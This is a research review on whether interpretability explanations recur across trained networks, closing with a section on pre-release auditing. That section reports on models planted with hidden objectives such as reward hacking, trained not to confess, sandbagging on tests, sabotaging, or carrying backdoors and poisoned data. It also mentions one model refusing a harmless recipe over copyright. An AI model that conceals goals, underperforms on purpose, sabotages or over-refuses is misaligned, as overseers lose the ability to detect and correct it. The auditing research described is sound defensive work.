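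In a still broader, geometric version of the claim, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that every architecture they studied, including the MLP with a torus in its first layer, computes the same map from a torus to a circle in different ways. But once the numbers are placed on a circle, a pair of them is a point on a torus and their sum is a point on a circle. The map is then modular addition itself, so any network that gets the sums right must compute it somehow.

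Defenders of the unified account can reasonably reply that it still excludes many possible solutions. A network could have memorised a table, used the solution without single-frequency waves that Morwani and colleagues constructed, or used Clock as Nanda and colleagues described it, with the multiplication complete before the first MLP layer. McCracken and colleagues examined thousands of networks and found the same kind of neuron in almost all the first layers. The two measures that separated Clock from Pizza may largely reflect how similar the phases are, which varies by degrees. If so, classifying a network as either Clock or Pizza divides a continuous range into two categories.

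The opposing case is that two networks that fail on different sums after the same ablation differ in a way that a mechanistic explanation ought to capture. A continuous path may connect them, but that fact alone does not predict which sums each will fail on. On present evidence, the simple neuron is the best common explanation of the first layer, provided that researchers also report the phases. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem describes what the circles do together, but it is too general to explain any one network.

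### How widely an explanation recurs and how much it fixes

As with the six algorithms for checking a list of numbers, the more abstract description recurs more often. This is a matter of logic, since every network that fits a specific description also fits any general one that it implies. The higher recurrence of the general description is therefore no evidence that it is the better explanation. In the case of modular addition, the descriptions form a rough scale:

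| Description | Where it holds | Which sums fail with one circle left |
|---|---|---|
| The network combines approximate cosets from several frequencies | All the architectures tested | Left open |
| First-layer neurons add one wave for each input | Nearly all first layers | Depends on the phases |
| The same, with equal phases | Closely with constant attention, less closely with ordinary attention | Mainly opposite pairs |
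| The frequency and phases of every neuron | One network | Fixed for each sum |

A description general enough to fit every network can leave out details needed to intervene on any one of them. Modulo 113, there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. If all were equally likely, fewer than one seed in three million would learn the same five as the network of Nanda and colleagues (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The description "it uses five frequencies" could hold for every seed, but someone who wants to delete those frequencies from a particular network needs to know which five it uses.

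Recurrence is a fair way to compare explanations that are about equally specific. Clock and Pizza can be compared this way because both specify how a circle turns two inputs into a score, and they make different predictions for pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem is less specific than either, so counting the networks that fit each explanation would favor it for being vague.

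A general explanation can also account for the details of individual networks if it includes a rule for working them out. He, Wang and colleagues provide part of such a rule. In their analysis, the frequencies within each neuron compete during training, and the one that starts with the largest weight and the best-aligned phases wins. The rule is the same for every seed, but it could be applied to a particular network's initial weights to predict which frequency each neuron will learn. Their theory mostly concerns squaring neurons in small networks.

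The algorithms that networks use for modular addition and modular multiplication were thought to be different but turned out to be the same. Networks trained on multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, unlike networks trained on addition, and researchers had inferred a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do this because the numbers were analysed in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which include every number except 0. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up $3^5$, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, each neuron has a clear frequency, as in networks that add, and multiplication becomes addition on a circle. The correspondence is exact, so anyone who knows which circle a multiplying network uses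 can translate every prediction about addition into one about multiplication, including which products should fail when that circle is removed.

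## How training data and settings decide which algorithm is learned

On modular addition, networks went from learning the Pizza algorithm to learning the Clock algorithm as researchers relaxed a constraint on their attention. Training data can have a similar effect, since a network may learn one algorithm from fifty tasks and another from fifty thousand. To define a reference class, researchers therefore need to know where changes in settings or training data lead to a different algorithm.

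### Recalling old tasks or working out new ones

The most detailed evidence concerns in-context learning, which here means learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of eight numbers. The prompt contains up to 16 inputs $x_j$ with their targets $y_j=w^\top x_j+\text{noise}$, and the model predicts each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew the training tasks from a fixed list and varied the list's length.

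A model could solve these problems by recalling the list. It would compare the examples with every training task $w_i$ and average the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit:

$$\hat w_{\mathrm{recall}}=\sum_i p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, it could ignore the list and infer the task from the examples alone by ridge regression, which penalises large values of $w$:

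$$\hat w_{\mathrm{infer}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists their targets. Recalling gives the lowest possible error on the training tasks, and inferring gives the lowest on new tasks from the distribution that produced the list.

In a one-dimensional example with $\sigma^2=0.25$, the only training tasks are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3". The prompt shows that 1 gives 5 and 2 gives 10. A model that recalls training tasks will use 3, the closer multiplier, and predict 9 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier $w$ as 25/5.25, or about 4.76, and predicts 14.3, close to the correct answer of 15.

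With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the recall formula. With more training tasks, they increasingly outperformed it on new ones. Raventós and colleagues then located a threshold by training on more examples of each task. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra examples moved the model's predictions towards recall. Above about 33,000, they moved the predictions towards ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss.

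The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. In a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width to that transformer raised it. The threshold roughly doubled whenever the number of dimensions doubled. Weight decay lowered it, and also made attention heads more stable in some language models.

### Four algorithms for one task

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used sequences generated by Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, and a table gives the probability of every transition. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each. A two-layer transformer had to predict the next state, and Park and colleagues identified four algorithms it might use:

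| | Using how often each state occurs | Using which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find training chains with similar state frequencies and apply their tables | Find training chains likely to produce these transitions and apply their tables |
| Infer | Predict each state in proportion to how often it has occurred | Predict what has followed the current state so far |

For example, after the sequence A B A B A C A, inferring from frequencies gives A a probability of 4/7. Inferring from transitions gives B a probability of about 2/3, because B followed two of the three earlier As. A variant of the induction head can do the second calculation.

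Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which destroys its transitions but preserves its frequencies, so predictions should get much worse only if the network relies on transitions. The second, a test for recall, was to give the network sequences from an unfamiliar chain and infer a transition table from its predictions. If the network is recalling training tables, the inferred table should be closer to them than to an equal number of new ones.

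They also looked for the training tables inside the networks by matching rows of the tables to the outputs of single neurons. In a network trained on four chains, the average error was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for unseen ones. In a network trained on 2,048 chains, the errors were 0.17 and 0.18, so there was little sign that its single neurons had stored the training tables.

The researchers mapped which algorithm dominated at each combination of diversity and training time, and called the map's regions phases. After enough training, networks recalled if there were few chains and inferred if there were many. With intermediate numbers of chains, the algorithm changed during training. With 64 chains, the network first inferred from frequencies and then from transitions. After about 1,000 of its 108,000 training steps, it began moving slowly towards recall. Its performance on the training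 chains kept improving smoothly while its performance on new chains deteriorated. If researchers compare two such networks after different amounts of training, they may find different algorithms even though the networks would have used the same one at the same step.

The algorithm a network uses can also depend on the length of the prompt. At intermediate diversity, some networks mostly recalled when the prompt was short and inferred when it was long, so no single algorithm describes them. Trott notes that researchers could include the prompts in the definition of a model instance, though this would make it even harder to choose a reference class.

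Other settings moved the boundaries between phases. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it inferred from transitions. With two states instead of ten, even 2,048 chains were rarely enough. When each token already encoded the latest transition, networks did not go through a phase of recalling from frequencies.

The effect of width also depends on what counts as equal training. When Park and colleagues trained every network for 10,000 steps, wider networks seemed better at inferring. When they gave every network the same computation instead, the narrow networks learned to infer more readily. Equal computation meant many more steps for the narrow networks. "Trained in the same way" is therefore ambiguous when a reference class includes networks of different sizes. Park and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make claims about in-context learning that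 hold in every setting.

### What sets the boundaries

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain these phases as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Recalling fits the training data better, but it is more complex because the network has to store every task. They treat the network as a Bayesian learner that starts with a preference for simple strategies and updates on the training data. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log odds in favour of recall are

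$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\ln2\,\big(K_{\mathrm{recall}}^{\,\beta}-K_{\mathrm{infer}}^{\,\beta}\big)$$

where $\Delta L$ is how much lower the loss is with recall, and each $K$ is the complexity of a strategy, estimated by compressing its code and data. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network infers. The fit term grows with training, and the network switches to recall once that term is larger. Adding tasks makes recall more complex and reduces its advantage in fit, so the switch comes later. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. In each, the predicted weight on recall correlated at 0.98 or higher with how close the transformer's outputs were to those of recall. The fitted penalty on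 complexity was smaller in wider networks, which agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that width favours recall.

The formula also shows why conditions matter most near a boundary. It treats the network's predictions as a blend of the two strategies, in which recall has the weight

$$\frac1{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

Raising $\eta$ from 0, its value at the boundary, to 1 increases the weight from 0.50 to 0.73. Far from the boundary, raising $\eta$ from 4 to 5 only increases the weight from 0.982 to 0.993. Trained transformers also changed their behaviour rapidly near the predicted boundary. A network close to the boundary is likely to be using both strategies, so it is hard to count as an instance of either.

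This account predicts a network's outputs without using its weights, so it doesn't show which circuits produce those outputs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, returned to Markov chains and traced a circuit for each of the four algorithms by ablating one connection at a time. For networks that use transitions, they found evidence of two boundaries in the number of chains. The lower one results from a race between the inferring and recalling circuits. Above it, the inferring circuit takes the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, so with enough chains it forms before the recalling circuit. The upper boundary results from limited capacity, because beyond it the network can't reliably store and retrieve the chains.

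Between these boundaries, a network infers at first and then switches to recall. Gibson and colleagues found that the time before the switch grows roughly as $1/(K^*-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K^*$ is the upper boundary. Halving the distance to the upper boundary makes the inferring phase about four times as long.

Studies disagree about what long training does. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, further training only made networks more like ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even at high diversity, networks on the urn task kept moving slowly towards recall. If Gibson and colleagues are right, both can happen, depending on whether the number of tasks is above the upper boundary. However, they inferred that boundary partly by extrapolating from shorter phases, and networks just below it could keep inferring throughout any practical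 training run. Ten such networks might all use the same algorithm when training ends, but switch to a different one if trained for longer.

Even networks in the same phase may use different circuits. Gibson and colleagues showed that in some architectures, a simplified version of the recalling circuit can also infer optimally.

Theorists have begun to derive such phases from simpler models. In the model from *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), further training raises the error on new tasks when there are 10 training tasks but lowers it when there are 100. Recall and inference do not always compete, though. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), networks eventually settled on a combination of the two, and interactions with this later strategy helped in-context learning emerge.

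### Different algorithms from identical settings

Networks can also learn different algorithms when only the seed varies. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists, usually of 16 numbers. The networks saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All of them sorted test lists of the training length perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the others got almost none right.

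Only the networks that used both attention layers could also sort much longer lists. Part of the reason is that the one-layer solutions failed on consecutive numbers, which are rare in short random lists but more common in longer lists drawn from the same range. Gatmiry and colleagues could steer networks towards either solution by changing the scale of the initial weights in different layers, so the definition of a reference class should include initial scale. When the task was to find the smallest number, seeds again split into two types, but the one-layer solutions generalised better. A smaller difference between seeds appears in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where one seed had its specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second but reached about the same accuracy as the others.

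Even networks that share a starting point can disagree. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied. On the standard test, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

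The 100 copies differed widely on a diagnostic test of syntax. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest scores are what we would expect if a model treated a sentence as implied whenever all its words appear in the other one. McCoy and colleagues did not trace any circuits, but later evidence suggests that the copies differ internally too. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from the same weights fall into a few separate regions of low loss. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), sorting the copies by region gives essentially the same groups as sorting them by performance on this kind of question.

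### Data that make seeds disagree

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied which data produce such splits, using 50 seeds for each dataset. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that follows English grammar moves the main verb's auxiliary and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that follows a simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every training question. The models also learned to copy other statements unchanged, and the researchers varied the grammar of those statements.

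When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "who doesn't sing" above, none of the 50 runs learned the grammatical rule. When all of them had one, most runs learned it. Mixtures made the outcome less predictable. When 10% of the statements were the simpler kind, for instance, more runs were unstable, meaning their accuracy on unambiguous questions kept swinging up and down during training. The stable runs ended near either 0% or 100%. All the models answered questions like those in training perfectly, so the standard test could not reveal this split.

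The variety of the copied statements also mattered. Training on fewer than five sentence structures was stable, but models memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule. Training on between 5 and 20 was unstable, and the seeds disagreed. With at least 50, models reliably learned the grammatical rule. Qin and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise to larger models or to training on many tasks.

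Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar splits in what models can do. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the networks split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy one. As size increased, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size could wrongly conclude that the ability appears at a fixed size.

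They also reinitialised the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They continued training it on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, with 80 random reinitialisations for each mixture. When 5% of the data were multiple-choice questions, most models scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the models split into one cluster near 0% and another at or above 25%, the score from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher, as did all copies of a model three times as large with only 10%. The split also appeared in the loss, so it was not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. Two models in the higher-scoring cluster may still use different mechanisms.

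Ordinary language models can vary in the same way. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, at different times in different seeds, as heads learned to attend to the preceding token and to the token to be copied. Inserting these attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the ability appeared gave the model most of the ability.

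### Ten seeds far from a boundary and ten near one

Recurrence is therefore strong evidence about another network when the training settings lie deep inside a phase, but weak evidence when they lie near a boundary. Suppose two explanations of a network, algorithm A and algorithm B, both pass every test. Researchers then train ten more networks with the same settings but different seeds. If the settings lie far from any boundary and all ten networks use A, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12, or 0.92, that the original network does too. If the settings lie near a boundary and only six of the ten use A, the probability is 7/12, or 0.58.

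Another test of the original network then gives a result twice as probable under B as under A. The probability of A falls from 0.92 to 0.85 far from the boundary, and from 0.58 to 0.41 near it. Near the boundary, this weak test is enough to make B more probable than A, even though the ten other networks favored A. Pooling all twenty seeds would give a prior probability of 0.77 for A, which is too low far from the boundary and too high near it.

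The difference grows if the original network does not match the ten exactly. If it is slightly wider, the ten are still a good guide when the setup is far from the boundary, because a small change in width should leave A dominant. Near the boundary, the same change could lead most seeds to B.

Networks trained from different seeds can all learn the same algorithm even when the training settings are close to a boundary where they would learn another. Ten networks might all use A when trained on 20,000 tasks, even though all ten would have used B with 15,000. More seeds at 20,000 tasks would not reveal this, but a few runs with half and twice as many tasks might. Researchers with enough compute for ten runs may therefore learn more by using some of them to vary the data, the length of training, the width, the weight decay and the initial scale. The reference class can be broad if A persists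 throughout, but if changing one condition produces B instead, the class should include only networks on the same side of that change as the original.

For large language models, nobody knows where most of these boundaries lie. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks, let alone measure its task diversity. A single model could be far from a boundary for common tasks and close to one for rare tasks. Larger models are not necessarily farther from boundaries. They acquired abilities more reliably in the experiments on Pythia and Qwen, but extra width made recall more likely on the synthetic tasks.

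Developers usually train a large model only once, but checkpoints from that run can show whether a mechanism was still changing when training stopped. But *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* suggests that even a seemingly stable strategy may change with further training.

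## Auditing for mechanisms that only one network has

An auditor who examines a language model before its release is often looking for something that other models do not have, such as a hidden objective, a shortcut learned from unusual data, or a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger). An auditor who prefers explanations that recur across networks is biased against finding any of these.

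### How an audit can miss an added mechanism

An added mechanism usually leaves the ordinary one in place. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends products by comparing their descriptions with the customer's request. The auditor has already studied twenty reference models, which all work the same way. But further training has given the assistant a second mechanism, which slightly favours one supplier's products.

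The auditor has to decide whether the assistant only compares descriptions or also favours the supplier. For most requests, one product fits much better than the rest, so both explanations predict the same recommendation. Ablating the comparison mechanism ruins the recommendations in either case. If the auditor uses recurrence to choose between the explanations, they will report the familiar mechanism, which does exist, and omit the added one.

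Familiar explanations are especially tempting when methods of analysis disagree. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale tested whether circuit analysis could supply this documentation by converting each circuit found in GPT-2 small into a standard statement about its size and main layers. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73% of the time, and 59% when both analyses used the same scoring metric. Mahale argues that an audit is worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Auditors who always chose the best-known explanation would agree much more often, even when that explanation was incomplete.

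### Where the prior comes from

Suppose the auditor finds that the supplier's products win close calls suspiciously often, a result ten times as probable if the assistant has the added mechanism as if it does not. None of the 20 reference models has the mechanism, so Laplace's rule gives a prior probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%, that the assistant has it. The evidence changes the odds from 1:21 to 10:21, or about 32%. The auditor would conclude that the assistant probably does not favour the supplier.

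Suppose the auditor also knows that the supplier provided some of the assistant's training data, and that about one in five models trained on data from an interested company has favoured that company. The prior is then 20%, and the same evidence raises the odds from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71%.

The prior of 4.5% is unjustified because the assistant is not exchangeable with the reference models, which never saw the supplier's data. They would lack the mechanism whether or not such data can produce it, so they provide no evidence about what the data did to the assistant. Adding more reference models of the same kind would make the error worse. With 1,000 of them, the prior would be 1/1,002, and the same evidence would raise the probability to only about 1%.

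The 20% prior is only as reliable as the record it is based on, but it does not need to be exact. When the evidence favors the added mechanism by 10 to 1, any prior above 1/11, or about 9%, makes that mechanism more likely than not.

The reference models are more useful for judging the evidence. If the auditor runs the same test on all 20 and none appears to favour a supplier, the estimated rate of false alarms by Laplace's rule is about 1/22. If the test also detects 45% of models that have such a mechanism, a positive result is about ten times as probable with the mechanism as without it (0.45 ÷ (1/22) ≈ 10). A positive result for the assistant is therefore stronger evidence of an added mechanism when the other models don't show the behaviour. Copies of the assistant trained without the supplier's data would be a better control, since something else in its training might also cause false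 alarms.

An audit also need not stop at the more probable explanation. Let $p$ be the probability that the mechanism exists, $L$ the loss that finding it would prevent, and $c$ the cost of looking further. Looking further is worthwhile if

$$pL>c$$

Even at 4.5%, the auditor should continue if the loss would be more than 22 times the cost.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers are graded (reward hacking) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the auditor makes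 the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things the model has learned to hide when it speaks as the assistant. In a similar exercise by another group, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to their inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify them.

Human teams cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have also used language models as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

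Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

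The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. Adding the best tool, which collects the model's continuations of many varied raw texts, raised this to 58%. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51% for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

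Some of the failures resemble the shopping example. One planted behaviour was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Agents received summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy, a well-known fault of language models. The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read these summaries often tested for self-preservation, which other agents almost never did, and their overall success rate was only 30.9%. These agents misidentified behaviours, but auditors with a catalogue of standard circuits could misidentify circuits in the same way.

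Examining a model's internals sometimes helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. Agents limited to conversation identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Agents with a sparse autoencoder saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led them to ask about AI policy, and they succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. However, agents using either of two tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16.

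Every model in this benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often auditors flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports audits of two harmless models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

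### Training data that appear harmless

Two findings from late 2026 suggest that the auditor of the shopping assistant should be cautious about lowering the 20% prior after finding nothing suspicious in the supplier's data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once researchers add clean data of a similar kind. They suggest that the contrast with the clean examples leads the model to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

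The second finding affects which reference networks an auditor should train. A network trained only on the suspicious data and one trained only on the rest might both lack a backdoor that a network trained on all the data would have, so the auditor should not count those two networks as evidence against the backdoor. To learn what the suspicious data contribute, the auditor should compare a network trained on all the data with one trained on all but the suspicious data.

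### Subtracting what two models share

Auditors can set aside the mechanisms that recur across networks and study those that remain, rather than using recurrence to choose an explanation. Model diffing does this by comparing the internals of two models, often a base model and a fine-tuned (further trained) version of it.

A simple method, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), is to run both models on the same unrelated web text and subtract their activations. At each of the first five token positions $j$, the average difference over $N$ texts is

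$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{base}}(x)\big)$$

The researchers looked at which words this difference makes more probable, and added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers changed. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data made up only of number sequences. Its difference made the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" more probable. Across 33 fine-tuned models, an auditing agent with these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

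This may make auditing look easier than it is. The researchers suspect that the differences are so easy to read because the models overfitted to data on a single subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so a mechanism that arises during broad training might leave a much fainter trace. *AuditBench* acknowledges that its models may be unrealistically easy to audit for the same reason.

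Crosscoders compare two models in more detail by learning one dictionary of features for both. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Features specific to the chat version responded to requests for harmful instructions, to false statements by the user and to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of these features were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. The method cannot show whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active.

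To compare models from different developers, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model, so that a reserved feature could not help reconstruct the other model's activations. In Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama 3.1 8B had a feature for American exceptionalism. In GPT-OSS-20B, they unexpectedly found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

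Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find leads and then testing them by intervention. Even when intervention confirms a feature, only that representation is exclusive to the model. Llama, for example, may well contain information about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for agreeing with them.

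The choice of comparison model determines what the method can find. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B also had a feature for alignment with the Party. If that model had been compared with Qwen3-8B, the feature would probably have been classed as shared and not flagged. Likewise, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base will not reveal a backdoor that the base already had.

Auditors may not always need to examine models' internals to find differences between them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that asking a language model to describe how two models' behaviour differs worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. But comparing outputs can reveal a backdoor only if some of the prompts trigger it. Comparing activations can have the same weakness, although some planted behaviours leave traces in unrelated text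 and can be detected without a trigger.

### Shared features that look exclusive, and exclusive ones that disappear

A crosscoder can also be wrong about which features the two models share. Minder and colleagues traced one such error to a common training penalty, which charges each feature

$$f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

where $f_j$ is how active feature $j$ is, and the two vectors are its directions in the base and chat models. This causes the uneven shrinkage that *ChronoLens* guards against, which can make a feature that is merely weaker in the base model seem exclusive to the chat model.

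The same error can occur when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature, or with two features that are always active together, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, because the two lengths add up to the same total. If the crosscoder uses two features, each appears to be specific to one model, even though both models have the concept.

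To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and asked how well it could explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\sum_x\big\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations. The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a feature exclusive to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive failed a version of this test.

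The fix was to replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. Two features use up more of the limit than one, so training favors representing a shared concept with a single feature. Most features that this version identified as exclusive to the chat model passed the test.

The features most exclusive to the chat model also mattered more to its behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features that looked most exclusive, added half of them at a time to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the less exclusive half closed 6%. But over whole responses, what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its features together, so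 an auditor who reads only the list of features will miss much of the difference.

The opposite error is to miss a feature that only one model has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The resulting changes are small and rarely active, so representing them hardly improves the crosscoder's reconstruction, and shared features take up almost all of its capacity. The two models would then look nearly identical to an auditor, even though the missing features might control the behaviour being audited.

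Kassem and colleagues set aside places for features that are not shared, and added a term to the training loss that makes these features predict the difference between the models:

$$\big\lVert(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{base}})z_\Delta\big\rVert^2$$

where $z_\Delta$ holds the activations of the features that are not shared, and each $W$ holds their directions in one model. In ten fine-tuned models, the method found features that changed the planted behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. It did about as well as simply subtracting the activations.

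An auditor can use recurrence to check model diffing itself by repeating the analysis on the same models. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder from three seeds, the broad feature for alignment with the Party appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. A feature that recurs across runs is less likely to be an accident of one crosscoder's training. A mechanism's absence from other models does not count against it in this test. Even a feature's absence from one run is only weak evidence against it, since interventions had confirmed the effect of the American exceptionalism feature that one run missed.

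### What familiar circuits contribute to an audit

Defenders of the recurrence criterion can reasonably say that nobody has time to audit a model from scratch. An auditor who knows how induction heads work can recognise them quickly and spend more time on less familiar components. Knowing the usual circuit also makes departures easier to notice. For example, the copy-suppression heads in Pythia stood out because they help with a task on which the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 hinder the right answer.

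To use a familiar circuit in this way, an auditor has to measure what it leaves unexplained. An average over ordinary text can hide a rare mechanism. Suppose a backdoor is active on one prompt in 100,000, and leaving it out of the explanation adds 5 nats to the loss on that prompt. The average loss rises by only 0.00005 nats, so the explanation seems almost perfect despite omitting the backdoor. The auditor therefore needs inputs chosen to activate possible additions, including inputs that resemble any unusual training data. A familiar component can also take part in an added mechanism, so recognising it is not a reason to stop testing it.

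Bali and colleagues warn that circuits which do not recur across seeds may be accidents of one training run, and that relying on them could be dangerous in fields such as medicine. Their example is a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers who want to learn about the disease should check whether the circuit appears in other training runs, because they can't learn about biology from an accident of one run. But a hospital that uses this model needs to know about the circuit even if no other run would produce it, because it will affect the hospital's patients.

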